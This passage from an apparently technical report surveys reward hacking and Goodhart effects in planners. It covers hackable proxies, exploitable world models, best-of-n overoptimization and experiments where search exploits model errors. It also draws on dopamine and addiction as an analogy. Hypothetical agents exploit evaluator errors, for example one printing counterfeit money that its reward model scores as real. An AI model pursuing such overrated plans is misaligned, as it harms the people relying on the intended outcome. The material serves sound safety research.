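A planner can choose the best option and still overestimate its value. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for three options with evenly spaced values, again with errors of standard deviation 1. When the three values are equal, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 on average. When they are 1 apart, the average shortfall is still 0.54, but the chosen option is the best one 73% of the time. When they are 3 apart, the shortfall is 0.07 and the choice is right 98% of the time. An evaluator that overestimates every plan by 2 leads to the same choice as a perfect one, because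 a shared error doesn't change how the plans rank.

### When more search helps and when it hurts

In the table, a wider search made things worse because it added only worthless plans. Suppose instead that the plans differ in real value, and that these values also follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. On average, half of a plan's score above the average then comes from error. The top-scoring plan of 10 scores about 2.2 and is worth about 1.1, while the top-scoring plan of 1,000 scores about 4.6 and is worth about 2.3. The score overstates the plan's value in both cases, but the wider search finds a plan worth about twice as much.

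This result depends on how likely very large errors are. If errors follow a normal distribution, very large ones are extremely rare. Fewer than 1% of draws that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean reach 5, and the largest of ten billion draws is on average only about 6.4 standard deviations above the mean. If the distribution is heavy-tailed, the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential, so a search is much more likely to find an enormous error.

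The title of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The post treats each score as the plan's real value plus an independent error, and examines how much of a very high score is likely to come from each.

A score of 10 can be split between value and error in different ways. If both are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the density of each at x is proportional to exp(−x²/2). An even split then has a density proportional to exp(−25), compared with exp(−50) for a score that is entirely error. The even split is about 70 billion times as likely, so high scores tend to come with high value. If both densities are instead proportional to exp(−√|x|), which is heavy-tailed, the figures are exp(−4.5) for the even split and exp(−3.2) for the score that is entirely error, which makes the second nearly four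 times as likely. High scores then tend to be almost all value or almost all error. If the error has the heavier tail, it accounts for nearly all of the highest scores.

As the planner searches harder in that last case, the real value of the winning plan rises and then falls back. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the errors are independent of the plans' value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than the value does, the plans with the very highest scores are worth no more on average than plans picked at random. They also prove that if the errors have light enough tails and there is no upper limit to how good a plan can be, the real value grows without limit.

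The "catastrophe" in the first result is that the plan the search selects is no better on average than a random one. It can't be worse on average while the errors are independent, because a better plan always needs a smaller error in its favour to reach a given score. A planner can do worse than random only if the errors are larger or more favourable for bad plans.

The errors in real reward models do seem to depend on the quality of the text being scored. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language models, which score text. Most of their samples gave roughly normal scores, which suggests light-tailed errors. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores and found none high enough to suggest a heavy tail. By their theorem, harder optimization should therefore have kept improving the text, but earlier experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues had found that it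 eventually made the text worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on quality, because the features that give a text a large error may be ones that people dislike.

They also show that requiring errors to be independent of a plan's real value is a demanding condition. Suppose real values follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. An evaluator makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary plans, those within 1 of the average, and no errors on better or worse plans. It is unbiased and its errors have light tails. It is also more accurate than an evaluator that makes errors of this size on every plan, but it is worse to search with. An ordinary plan with a lucky error scores 6 or more over a million times as often as a plan that is really worth that much, so the planner ends up with a lucky ordinary plan however hard it searches.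 If errors of the same size were independent of real value, the real value of the chosen plan would keep rising as the planner searched harder.

The errors a planner encounters most likely depend on how far its plan strays from the training data. According to *Search or Scoring?* (2026), which studies planners that work from camera images, a world model predicts well near its training data and worse further away. While the errors are small, a planner usually fails because it never considered the right action, so more search can help. Once the errors are large, the planner picks the actions the model overrates most, and more search makes this worse.

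Suppose ordinary plans are worth 1 and the reward model's errors on them have a standard deviation of 0.2, while strange plans are worth −1 and the errors on them have a standard deviation of 2. If the planner considers three plans of each kind, the best ordinary plan scores about 1.2 on average and the best strange one about 0.7. If it considers a hundred of each, the averages rise to about 1.5 and 4, so the wider search replaces a useful plan with a harmful one.

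Testing a reward model on examples held out from its training may not reveal the problem, because those examples resemble the training data. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) reports results from simulated robots. In a task with a drawer, one reward model was right on 88% of held-out examples, but its scores for the planner's proposed plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with their true reward. Another model, for a hopping robot, did better on the planner's proposals, with a correlation of 0.66 compared with just 0.08 on the labelled data. To find out whether a reward model is safe to plan with, designers have to test it on the plans the planner proposes.

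### Which part made the mistake?

Three parts of the agent contribute to a plan's score, and an error in any of them can inflate it:

- **The reward model.** The robot correctly predicts that it will be under the skylight, and the reward model overrates that state.
- **The value function.** The robot's past runs often passed the supply cupboard shortly before a good score, so the value function rates standing at the cupboard highly. A plan that ends there looks good, although the robot has no mop and won't clean anything.
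- **The world model.** The robot predicts that one fast pass with the mop will leave the floor spotless. A spotless floor would indeed deserve a 1, but the real floor will still be dirty.

To find the source of the error, designers can carry out the plan and compare what happened with what the robot imagined. If the imagined floor was wrong, the world model was wrong. If the imagined floor was right, they can ask a person to score the floor and compare that score with the reward model's prediction. An error in the value function takes longer to find, because they have to let the robot continue past the last imagined step to see how much reward follows.

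The right fix depends on the source of the error. If a person scored every imagined floor perfectly, that would remove the error about the skylight but not the one about the fast mopping. Better scoring could even hide the mopping error, because every imagined state would be scored correctly.

### Hackable reward functions

The statistics so far treat errors as random. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask instead whether a proxy, an imperfect stand-in for the true reward, could ever mislead an optimizer. Their true reward is the intended reward in this report, and the proxy could be a learned reward model.

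Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under one reward function, and J₂(π) the total under another. The two functions are hackable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy reward function and the true reward function are hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite order. If no such pair exists, they are unhackable, and switching to a policy with a higher proxy reward can never lower the true reward.

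Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true reward of 1. A proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which has twice the true reward. The proxy and the true reward are therefore a hackable pair. If the proxy rewards cleaning both the attic and the bedroom, the pair is unhackable. That proxy gives no extra reward for cleaning the kitchen, but it never ranks a worse outcome above a better one.

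The proxy is no longer safe if the robot can clean a room with a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose one robot always cleans the attic and nothing else, while another cleans the attic 90% of the time and always cleans the kitchen. The two-room proxy gives the first robot 1 and the second 0.9, but their true rewards are 1 and 1.9.

More generally, Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include every small variation on some policy, an unhackable pair of reward functions must either rank all the policies identically or include one that gives every policy the same reward. A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two reward functions use truly different weights, some small change to the policy will raise one total and lower the other. It doesn't help to consider only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy, or nearly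 deterministic, because each of those sets still contains every small variation on some policy. But for a finite list of policies, useful unhackable proxies nearly always exist.

The definition is strict. A hackable proxy may never cause trouble, because the optimizer may never find the policies on which the proxy and the true reward disagree. The definition also counts disagreements that nobody would worry about. For example, a proxy for washing dishes would give a low score to a robot that solved climate change and left the dishes dirty, but a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to discover that policy.

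*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a less strict definition, which compares the result of optimization with a starting point. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as the way the agent behaves now. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) writes its condition for a hackable proxy as

J_true(best policy under the proxy) < J_true(reference policy)

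This condition is closer to what designers fear. The office robot's evaluator meets it if we take ordinary cleaning as the reference, because the highest-scoring policy parks the robot under the skylight and leaves the floor dirty.

### Exploitable world models

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies the same idea to the world model. The reward function is now correct, and only the predictions about what actions lead to may be wrong. Let T be the true rules by which the world changes and T′ the agent's model of them. The pair is exploitable if there are two policies such that

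J_T(π) > J_T(π′) and J_T′(π′) > J_T′(π)

Reality then favours π, but an agent that plans with the model will prefer π′.

The main theorem closely resembles the earlier one. If the available policies include every small variation on some policy, any error in the world model that changes the ranking of the policies makes the model exploitable, unless all the policies are equally good in the model or in reality.

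The proof needed a new method because total reward is not a weighted sum of the model's predictions. An early mistake changes which states come later, and therefore the effect of later mistakes. The new method uses small changes to a policy. At any policy, one direction of change most improves the real result, and one most improves the predicted result. If these directions differ, some small change improves the predicted result but worsens the real one, so the original and changed policies form an exploiting pair. If the directions agree at every policy, the ranking of all policies by predicted result must match their ranking by real result.

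The paper also shows that every case of model exploitation corresponds to a case of reward hacking. When the model ranks two policies in the wrong order, we can construct a reward function from how often each policy actually takes each action in each state. The function gives positive reward for what the overrated policy does more often than the other policy, and negative reward for what it does less often. The overrated policy then scores higher under this function in the real world, as it did under the faulty model, so the function is hackable with respect to the true reward.

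A wrong reward function can cause reversals that no wrong world model can. Suppose the true reward function rewards pressing a left button and the proxy rewards pressing a right one, whatever state the agent is in. The two functions are clearly hackable. But no error in the world model could produce the same mistake, because the reward depends only on which button the agent presses, so predictions about later states make no difference.

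World models are also harder to make safe when a planner compares a finite list of plans. Skalse and colleagues proved that such a planner can in principle have a useful unhackable reward function, though *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a small condition to their result. The same paper gives a counterexample to the matching claim about world models and leaves open whether any simple condition would make that claim true.

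It does offer a guarantee if designers can tolerate small mistakes. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1 at each step, and let ε be the largest tolerable reversal. A reversal counts as larger than ε only if reality prefers one policy by more than ε and the model prefers the other by more than ε. Let δ measure the model's worst error, as the largest share of probability that it assigns to the wrong next states after any single action. No reversal larger than ε can occur if the planning horizon is at most

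H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The horizon here is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A discount factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps, and 0.99 gives 100.

Suppose the designers accept reversals of up to 1, the maximum reward for a single step. With a worst error of 1%, the safe horizon is 11 steps. To plan safely over 101 steps, about ten times as many, they must reduce the worst error to 0.01%, a hundred times smaller.

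The guarantee is hard to use in practice because δ is the worst error anywhere. A model may be accurate in every room the robot has visited but very inaccurate in one it hasn't. If it is completely wrong about a single action there, δ is 1 and the safe horizon drops to 2 steps. A planner may well do fine over longer horizons, since the theorem guarantees only that nothing worse than ε can happen within H. But designers can't leave unvisited rooms out of the calculation, because that is where a wide search is most likely to find overrated plans.

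### Incoherent behaviour or competent pursuit of the wrong thing?

Those who describe the planner as an adversary also argue, reassuringly, that searching too hard will make it behave incoherently rather than competently pursue an alien goal. In their view, its search is useful only as far as the reward model is accurate, so too much search will lead it to choose plans that fit the model's noise.

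This is plausible when the errors are like noise. Suppose the robot plans again after every action, and each new set of imagined futures brings new errors. It may head for a window, find on the way that the window no longer scores well, and turn towards a mirror. *Goodhart in the Planner* reports a pattern like this in a task where a simulated robot had to slide a plate. As the planner searched harder, even the learned scorer gave lower ratings to the robot's actual behavior. The paper interprets this as the planner chasing plans that look good at first but score worse when it plans again.

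Systematic errors are different because they recur every time the agent plans. Suppose an agent has to obtain a million dollars, and its evaluator learned from examples in which all the money was real. The evaluator never had to tell real notes from fake ones, so it rates both equally highly. Suppose also that the agent's world model is good enough to work out how to print counterfeit money. A plan to print the money then scores as well as a plan to earn it, and may be easier to carry out. The evaluator will still rate counterfeit money highly each time the agent plans again, so the agent can keep to the same plan while it buys paper, mixes ink and avoids the police.

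The agent in this example is exploiting its reward model: it prints fake notes because its evaluator rates them as money. It would gain nothing by altering its memory to believe it was rich, because, like the current-reward-function agent, it judges plans by its present standard. Its behavior is coherent, since any agent that maximizes a fixed function makes consistent choices, however strange the function is.

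Defenders of learned values doubt that such an agent would propose counterfeiting, because training reinforced plans that earned real money, and forging money takes different steps. They also find it odd that a world model could represent counterfeiting while the evaluator, which takes the world model's predictions as input, fails to respond to it.

The second objection is weaker. The evaluator may have the information it needs to tell real money from fake, but if all the money in training was real, it had no chance to learn that the difference matters. The first objection has more force because an agent that chooses among familiar plans is unlikely to pick one that exploits the evaluator's errors, just as the face generator rarely draws anything but faces. But an agent inventive enough to suggest opening a print shop could easily suggest printing banknotes too.

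Experiments have also produced the systematic pattern. In the drawer task from *Goodhart in the Planner*, with labels generated by a program, the scorer's rating of what the robot did rose sharply as the planner searched harder, while the true result fell. The planner had apparently found states that the scorer reliably overrated.

So the reassuring conclusion holds for noisy errors but not for stable ones. Coherent behaviour based on a stable error can still be fairly harmless, as with the robot under the skylight, which only leaves the floor dirty. The counterfeiter is more worrying because its long plan can succeed only if its world model is right about nearly everything else, including ink and the police. An agent is therefore most likely to cause harm competently when it combines an accurate world model with an evaluator that has learned a slightly wrong idea of what counts as success.

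Suppose an agent prints counterfeit money because its learned reward model values counterfeit notes as highly as real ones. Experience would correct this error only if whoever supplies the reward could tell the notes apart. Otherwise, the rewards would reinforce the error each time the agent printed more.

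## How often do planners exploit their models in experiments?

Planners often exploit the errors in their models, but far from always. The most systematic test, in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, covers thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. In seven, the planner's final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that one of its earlier plans had solved. In the other six, the figure was 8% or less. Searches against learned reward models for text give similarly mixed results.

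### Executing the plan after every iteration

The planners in this test work from camera images in a simulator. Each receives a picture of the goal, and its world model predicts how the scene will look after a series of actions. Most of them search with the cross-entropy method:

1. The planner draws 300 random sequences of 25 actions from a bell-shaped distribution.
2. The world model predicts the result of each sequence. The planner gives it a cost, which is the distance between the predicted result and the goal picture.
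3. The planner keeps the 30 sequences with the lowest cost.
4. It fits a new distribution to those 30, so that the next draw resembles them.
5. It repeats this 30 times. The average of the last distribution is the plan.

The researchers ran this search as usual but executed the plan after every iteration, each time from the same starting point. If a later plan fails where an earlier one succeeded, the extra search made the plan worse.

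On the Wall task, an agent has to reach another room through a door. With a world model called DINO-WM, 56% of the plans succeeded after 11 iterations, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, while the predicted cost kept falling. A second world model, LeWM, showed a smaller decline on two other tasks:

| Task | Success at the best iteration | Success after 30 iterations | Earlier successes lost by iteration 30 |
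|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | 56% | 39% | 52% |
| Cube (a robot arm moves a cube) | 68% | 64% | 16% |
| TwoRoom (another door task) | 80% | 77% | 7% |

The last column overstates the harm. On Wall, 122 of the 148 problems had a successful plan at some iteration, but at most 83 had one at the same iteration, so the search was gaining and losing problems throughout. The final plans failed on 64 problems that had been solved earlier, but stopping at the best iteration would have solved only 25 more problems than the final plans did. Still, the losses were not just random fluctuation, because in all 61 cases on Wall where the researchers could compare the two plans, the failed final plan had a lower predicted cost than the earlier successful one.

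They also executed 50 candidate plans from single iterations on Wall. At iteration 10, on average 85% of the difference in predicted cost between two candidates also appeared in their real costs. By iteration 20 only 44% did, and the rest of the predicted difference was model error.

The highest rate came from MPPI, a related planner that averages its sampled plans, giving better ones more weight. With DINO-WM on Wall, it lost 75 of the 111 problems it had solved. The cross-entropy method with DINO-WM lost none of 46 problems in Push-T, where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block, and none of 50 in a maze. The thirteen combinations include every task in the DINO-WM and LeWM releases that has a success test, so the researchers did not select only the failures. But four of the seven bad cases come from Wall and may share a cause.

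The problem is older than these models. Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, studied planners for simulated motor control. In one case, the real return (the total reward) fell over the planner's iterations while the predicted return stayed high. They improved the plans by adding a second network, trained on the same trajectories as the world model, to keep the search close to familiar behaviour.

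### Why the model could not flag its own bad plans

A natural defence is to look for warning signs in the model's predictions. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube at separating failed plans from successful ones. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example scored 0.47 and 0.46, and the best of several other novelty measures scored 0.56 and 0.63.

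These scores fail because the search has already selected for predictions that look like success. A novelty score might well flag the office robot's skylight plan, because the imagined image is unlike anything in the robot's past runs. On Wall, however, all but one of the failed plans had a predicted end as close to the training data as a real image, even though the planned actions did not lead to it.

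The repair, called a round-trip check, tests whether the predicted states match the planned actions. A small network takes two successive predicted states and estimates the sum of the actions between them. Suppose a plan moves the agent right by a total of 10, but the predicted states show a change that normally goes with a total of 5. The check then penalizes the plan, which makes the planner less likely to keep it.

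With the check, success on Wall after 30 iterations rose from 39% to 76%, and the share of lost problems fell from 52% to 10%. On Cube, success rose from 64% to 79%. MPPI with a third world model, JEPA-WM, gained the most, rising from 56% to 94% on Wall. The check did not significantly help planners that rarely lost problems, and on Push-T with JEPA-WM, success dropped from 67% to 52%. It is therefore worth testing a planner before adding the check.

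The researchers also traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data. In the images, the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed only one. The world model learned both, so it predicted half the actual change in the agent's position. The planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. After the model was trained further on corrected positions, the planner succeeded 82% of the time without the check. The same training on the original positions gave a 42% success rate on a smaller set of 50 problems.

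The most dramatic result, 52%, therefore depends on mislabelled data, and we shouldn't take it as typical. But the model's accuracy on held-out data had looked normal, so the usual test would not have revealed the mistake. Cube also lost 16% of its problems, with no reported labelling error.

These errors are in the world model. The planners minimize the distance to a goal image, so they have no learned reward model to exploit. Their errors are like the office robot's mopping mistake, where it predicted the floor incorrectly, rather than its skylight mistake.

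The planner's measure of distance to the goal can also be misleading. Zhang and Li (2026), in *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, executed the candidate plans and applied the planner's distance measure to the resulting images. They scored the planner's choices on a scale where 0 means always picking the best candidate and 1 means picking at random. In a maze task, using real images instead of JEPA-WM's predictions improved the score from 0.61 to 0.06, so nearly all the error had come from the predictions. On Push-T, the score improved only from 0.58 to 0.53, so a perfect world model would have helped little, because the distance between images was a poor guide to which plan would succeed.

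### When more search helps

Planners can also search far too little. In Zhang and Li's experiments on Push-T with JEPA-WM, a single plan succeeded in 12.5% of trials when the planner scored 320 sequences and in 67.4% when it scored 9,000. On Wall with DINO-WM, the same increase raised the success rate from 16.0% to 64.6%.

The Wall result may not contradict the decline described above. Zhang and Li used a copy of DINO-WM that another team had trained, and their planner had different settings. They also compared only two amounts of search, so they would have missed a peak in between.

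*Search or Scoring?* tests whether a planner failed because it didn't find a good plan or because it scored plans badly. The researchers use the planner's own cost to score a known solution to the task. If the solution scores better than everything the planner tried, the planner would have chosen it had it found it, so more search may help. If the planner's failed plan scores as well or better, the scoring is at fault. On Push-T with DINO-WM, the planner didn't find the solution in 29 of 34 failures. On Metaworld, a set of tasks for a simulated robot arm, all 67 failures with the same type of model came from bad scores.

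The researchers then made the search four times larger. On Push-T, the number of solved tasks rose from 62 to 70 out of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. On Metaworld, the larger search lowered the predicted cost on 108 of 112 tasks, but the number solved fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM. With JEPA-WM it rose from 27 to 34, an increase that could be due to chance. The extra search on Metaworld was thus more often wasted than clearly harmful.

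Other block-pushing experiments show that the effect can be small. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026), 8 and 30 iterations both gave 96% success on Push-T. *When More Planning Hurts* (2026) describes a single scene in which the agent succeeded with four updates in one of its searches and failed with twelve, even though the twelve-update plan scored better.

Researchers have also damaged world models on purpose, which shows more directly that model errors cause the failures. *Search or Scoring?* gradually reduced the numerical precision of DINO-WM's predictor while keeping the Push-T tasks and the planner the same. At full precision, bad scores caused 22% of the failures on a set of development tasks. The share rose to 80% at 6 bits per number and 100% at 3 bits.

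*Planners Exploit Deterministic Error* (2026) compares two ways of rounding the numbers. Ordinary rounding always gives a particular plan the same error, so the planner can move towards plans with favourable errors over many iterations. Random rounding is redrawn at each iteration, so a plan that benefits from a lucky error once will probably not do so again. With ordinary rounding, success fell by up to 100 percentage points. In most of the affected cases, its prediction errors were no larger than those of a random scheme under which the planner did well. Success depended on whether the errors stayed the same, which fits the earlier distinction between stable and noisy errors.

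### Best-of-n sampling against a learned reward model

Best-of-n sampling is about the simplest way to search against a learned reward model. A language model writes n answers, the reward model scores them, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. Because the reward model scores finished answers, no world model is involved, and any mistake in the choice comes from the reward model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) ran the standard experiment in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons of pairs of answers, then used a small model to pick the best of n answers and scored that pick with the gold model. As n grew, the small model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and later fell.

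They described the gold score with a simple formula:

gold score = d × (α − β × d), where d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n)

Here d measures how far the selected answers differ from the language model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Best-of-n is a gentle form of search because d grows very slowly with n. If the score peaked at n = 100, the gain would not be fully lost until n reached about five million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

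Larger reward models and more training data both raised the gold score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were hardly better than chance. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the experiment with a much larger gold model and increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The highest achievable gold score grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If that curve continued, matching the gain from 600 to 300,000 a second time would take about 1.2 billion comparisons. Designers therefore can't expect more data to make a reward model safe to search without limit.

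Gold models are still only stand-ins, so tests with checkable answers are more informative. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, used a small language model and a small reward model on three sets of reasoning problems:

| Problems | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% | 8.5% |
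| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

On BigBench-Hard, the search eventually destroyed nearly all the accuracy that it had reached with fewer samples.

Such collapses are less common in broader surveys. *Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examined 65 pairs of a task and a reward model, with 32 answers to each question. The top-scoring eighth of the answers were correct less often than average in only six pairs, all of which involved writing computer programs. One reward model did best with two answers to choose from and was 5.9 percentage points worse with 32. Three others made results worse as soon as there was more than one answer to choose from, with losses of 7.6 to 17.1 points.

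Gui and colleagues also ran tests on GSM8K and MATH-500 with up to 256 answers. They found no statistically clear fall in accuracy when the reward models were given both question and answer in the normal format. Yu, Wu and Block had found such a fall on the same problems, but with a different reward model and twice as many answers. A reward model's errors can also occur only among its highest scores. The highest-scoring of 64 answers comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, while an error confined to the top 0.1% matters little until the number of answers approaches 1,000. A test with 32 answers therefore can't show that a reward model is safe with 512.

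Image generation gives another mild result. In *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (2026), a model picked the best of up to 32 pictures, and accuracy over all prompts was still rising at 32. In one category, prompts with new objects, accuracy peaked at 20 pictures and then fell by 0.6 points.

### Tree search over reasoning steps

Tree search is closer to what planners do, because it scores unfinished answers and decides which to continue. According to *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025), designers of most such methods assume they have the exact reward function. The survey *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026) warns that imperfect rewards can make accuracy fall as the search gets longer.

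Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, tested a simple planning method called beam search. A language model writes several possible first steps of a solution. A learned evaluator scores them, the program keeps the best few, and the model continues from those. The evaluator was either a value function, which estimates the chance of reaching the right answer, or a reward model, which judges whether each step is correct.

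The experiments compared beam search with writing the same number of complete solutions without guidance, and measured how often at least one solution was correct. On GSM8K, beam search with the reward model led by more than 20 percentage points when each method produced one solution, but it had fallen behind at 16 solutions and trailed by about 5 points at 32. On harder problems from MATH, beam search with the value function fell behind at 4 solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

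In 77% to 89% of the failures with the value function, the language model had written a step that could have led to the right answer, but the evaluator discarded it. The comparison with unguided sampling favors unguided sampling, because someone still has to find the correct solution among the 32. It shows that a faulty evaluator discards good options, but not that the final answer gets worse.

### How far from the training data do the failures lie?

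The reasoning experiments support the idea that evaluators fail more often on unfamiliar material. Yu, Li and Wang trained one set of models without the hardest level of MATH and tested them on it. With 32 solutions, beam search guided by the value function trailed unguided sampling by 32.8 points. The gap was 23.9 points when training had included that level.

In two experiments, choosing by a model's score did worse than a rule that stayed close to familiar behaviour. Yu, Wu and Block trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal features for typical answers to GSM8K problems, so a large prediction error marked an answer as unusual. In one test they ignored the reward model's score and picked the answer with the smallest error. With 512 samples on BigBench-Hard, this gave 22.1% accuracy, against 1.7% for picking the answer with the highest score. In *Search or Scoring?*,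 the average of 30 recorded demonstrations solved 127 of 168 new Metaworld tasks. When the agent used the world model to choose one of the same 30 demonstrations, it solved at most 87.

Being close to the training data is hard to define for a whole plan, though. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* limited every action to the range that appeared in training. On Wall, this reduced the share of lost problems from 52% to 37%. On Cube, it made no difference, because 97% of the actions were already within that range. The planner had combined familiar actions into a sequence whose outcome the model predicted wrongly.

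### What replanning repairs

Many agents, like the office robot, replan as they go. In Zhang and Li's experiments with JEPA-WM and the larger search, replanning raised success from 77.1% to 91.0% in the maze and from 73.6% to 87.5% on Wall, but added less than one percentage point on Push-T. *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models* (2026) found that replanning helped more when the planner looked far enough ahead to reach the goal. Replanning raised success from 36% to 52% with thirty imagined steps, but only from 23% to 30% with five.

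Replanning can also hide bad choices. After the larger search in the maze, Zhang and Li found that the top-scoring candidate succeeded 75.7% of the time, while a random candidate from the same final group succeeded 76.9% of the time. With replanning, the agent still succeeded 91% of the time, so its success rate did not show that picking the top-scoring candidate was no better than picking at random.

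Replanning does not remove the errors, because the agent starts each new search with the same faulty model. On Cube, the cross-entropy method solved 70% of the problems with replanning, and the round-trip check raised this to 81%. On Wall, success with replanning was already 88%, but the standard settings stop each search after 10 iterations, before most of the damage occurs. Replanning also helps only when the agent can try again. Best-of-n sampling returns one answer and stops, and the beam search never goes back to a step it has discarded.

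New training data could correct the model itself. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of collecting fresh judgments and retraining the reward model several times while using it to train a language model. In their formula, k rounds of retraining add an amount proportional to ln k to the final gold score, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from ten to twenty. They did not test this, and the calculation assumes that each new reward model is as hard to exploit as the first.

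## What do drugs that act on dopamine show about the two forms?

Drugs that act on dopamine show how tampering with a learning process can leave an agent with a faulty evaluator. Cocaine interferes directly with the dopamine signal that the brain learns from. Repeated doses can teach the user to overvalue the drug, and this still influences choices after each dose has worn off. Addiction therefore seems to combine the two forms of reward hacking, although experiments on rats only partly support this account.

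Writers on AI mostly use drugs as an example of tampering. For example, Majha and colleagues say that hedonic drugs can be seen as directly increasing the pleasure, or reward, that people experience. But neuroscientists have known since at least the early 2000s that pleasure and reward learning can occur separately, which changes what we can learn about machines from the comparison.

### Electrodes and dopamine

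Hibbard calls Ring and Orseau's delusion box a precise analogy to Olds and Milner's 1954 experiment, in which rats stimulated their own brains through an electrode. In both cases, the agent's own action increases its reward. People will also work for such stimulation, and according to *Addiction from a Computational Perspective* (Redish, 2021), both people and animals pass up many other rewards to get it. People can also describe how it feels, and Robert Heath reported in 1963 that the stimulation they sought most was not always the most pleasant.

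The electrodes released dopamine. In the early 1990s Wolfram Schultz's team recorded from dopamine cells in monkeys and found that the cells fired in a burst when a monkey received a surprising reward, but not when a cue had already predicted the reward. If the predicted reward didn't arrive, the cells paused. These responses don't fit researchers' long-held assumption that dopamine carried pleasure. In 1996 Read Montague and colleagues recognised the pattern as the error term in temporal-difference learning, a standard method in reinforcement learning.

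The cleaning robot's prediction error was simply the reward received minus the reward predicted. The temporal-difference version also counts the value of the situation the agent has just reached:

δ = r + γV(next state) − V(current state)

new V(current state) = old V(current state) + αδ

Here V is the value function, γ is the discount factor and α is the learning rate. Suppose a monkey sees a light and then gets juice, which gives a reward of 1. Let α be 0.5 and γ be 1. The light comes on at unpredictable times, so the value just before it comes on stays at 0.

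| Trial | Error when the light comes on | Error when the juice arrives | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.875 |
| After many | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The error moves from the juice to the light, as the dopamine bursts did. When the juice is due, a trained monkey's error is −1 if no juice comes and 0 if it does, though the monkey presumably enjoys the juice as much as before.

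### What cocaine changes

Nerve cells normally pump the dopamine they release back in through a protein called the dopamine transporter. Cocaine blocks this pump, so dopamine builds up in the gaps between cells. Amphetamine makes the cells release more dopamine, while nicotine and heroin raise dopamine levels indirectly. If the brain uses dopamine as an error signal for learning, each of these drugs makes any outcome register as better than expected, regardless of how good it was.

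The dopamine transporter can't fully explain cocaine's appeal. *Cocaine reward and locomotion stimulation in mice with reduced dopamine transporter expression* describes mice whose transporter activity was far below normal. These mice still came to spend more time in a chamber where they had received cocaine, and their preference was about as strong as that of ordinary mice. They had some transporter left for cocaine to block, so the result doesn't rule out dopamine, but it shows that cocaine's appeal doesn't simply rise and fall with the amount of transporter.

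Another difference is that cocaine changes the error, while the cleaning robot changes r in plan B. After the robot types 10 into the terminal, its prediction for plan B rises to 5, 7.5, 8.75 and eventually 10, at which point the error is 0 and learning stops. Cocaine adds to the error after the brain has subtracted its prediction, so a higher prediction can't cancel the added amount.

### A value that keeps growing

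Redish (2004), in *Addiction as a Computational Process Gone Awry*, turned this idea into a model of addiction. A drug in the model has two effects. It brings an ordinary reward R, which the agent can learn to predict, and it causes a dopamine surge D, which the agent can't. If we leave out discounting and assume that nothing of value follows the dose, the error is

δ = the larger of (R − V + D) and D

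The error after a dose is therefore never less than D, however highly the agent already values the drug. In some of the simulations R was 1 and D was only 0.025. With those figures and a learning rate of 0.5, we can compare the drug with honest work and with plan B:

| Times experienced | Clean floor, reward 1 | Typing 10 into the terminal | Drug, R = 1 and D = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.51 |
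| 6 | 0.98 | 9.84 | 1.01 |
| 86 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 2.01 |
| 166 | 1.00 | 10.00 | 3.01 |

The drug's value increases by 1 with every 80 further doses and never levels off. This depends on the rule that the error can't fall below D. If the model only added D to the ordinary error, the value would settle at 1.025, and the drug would be no different from a slightly larger reward.

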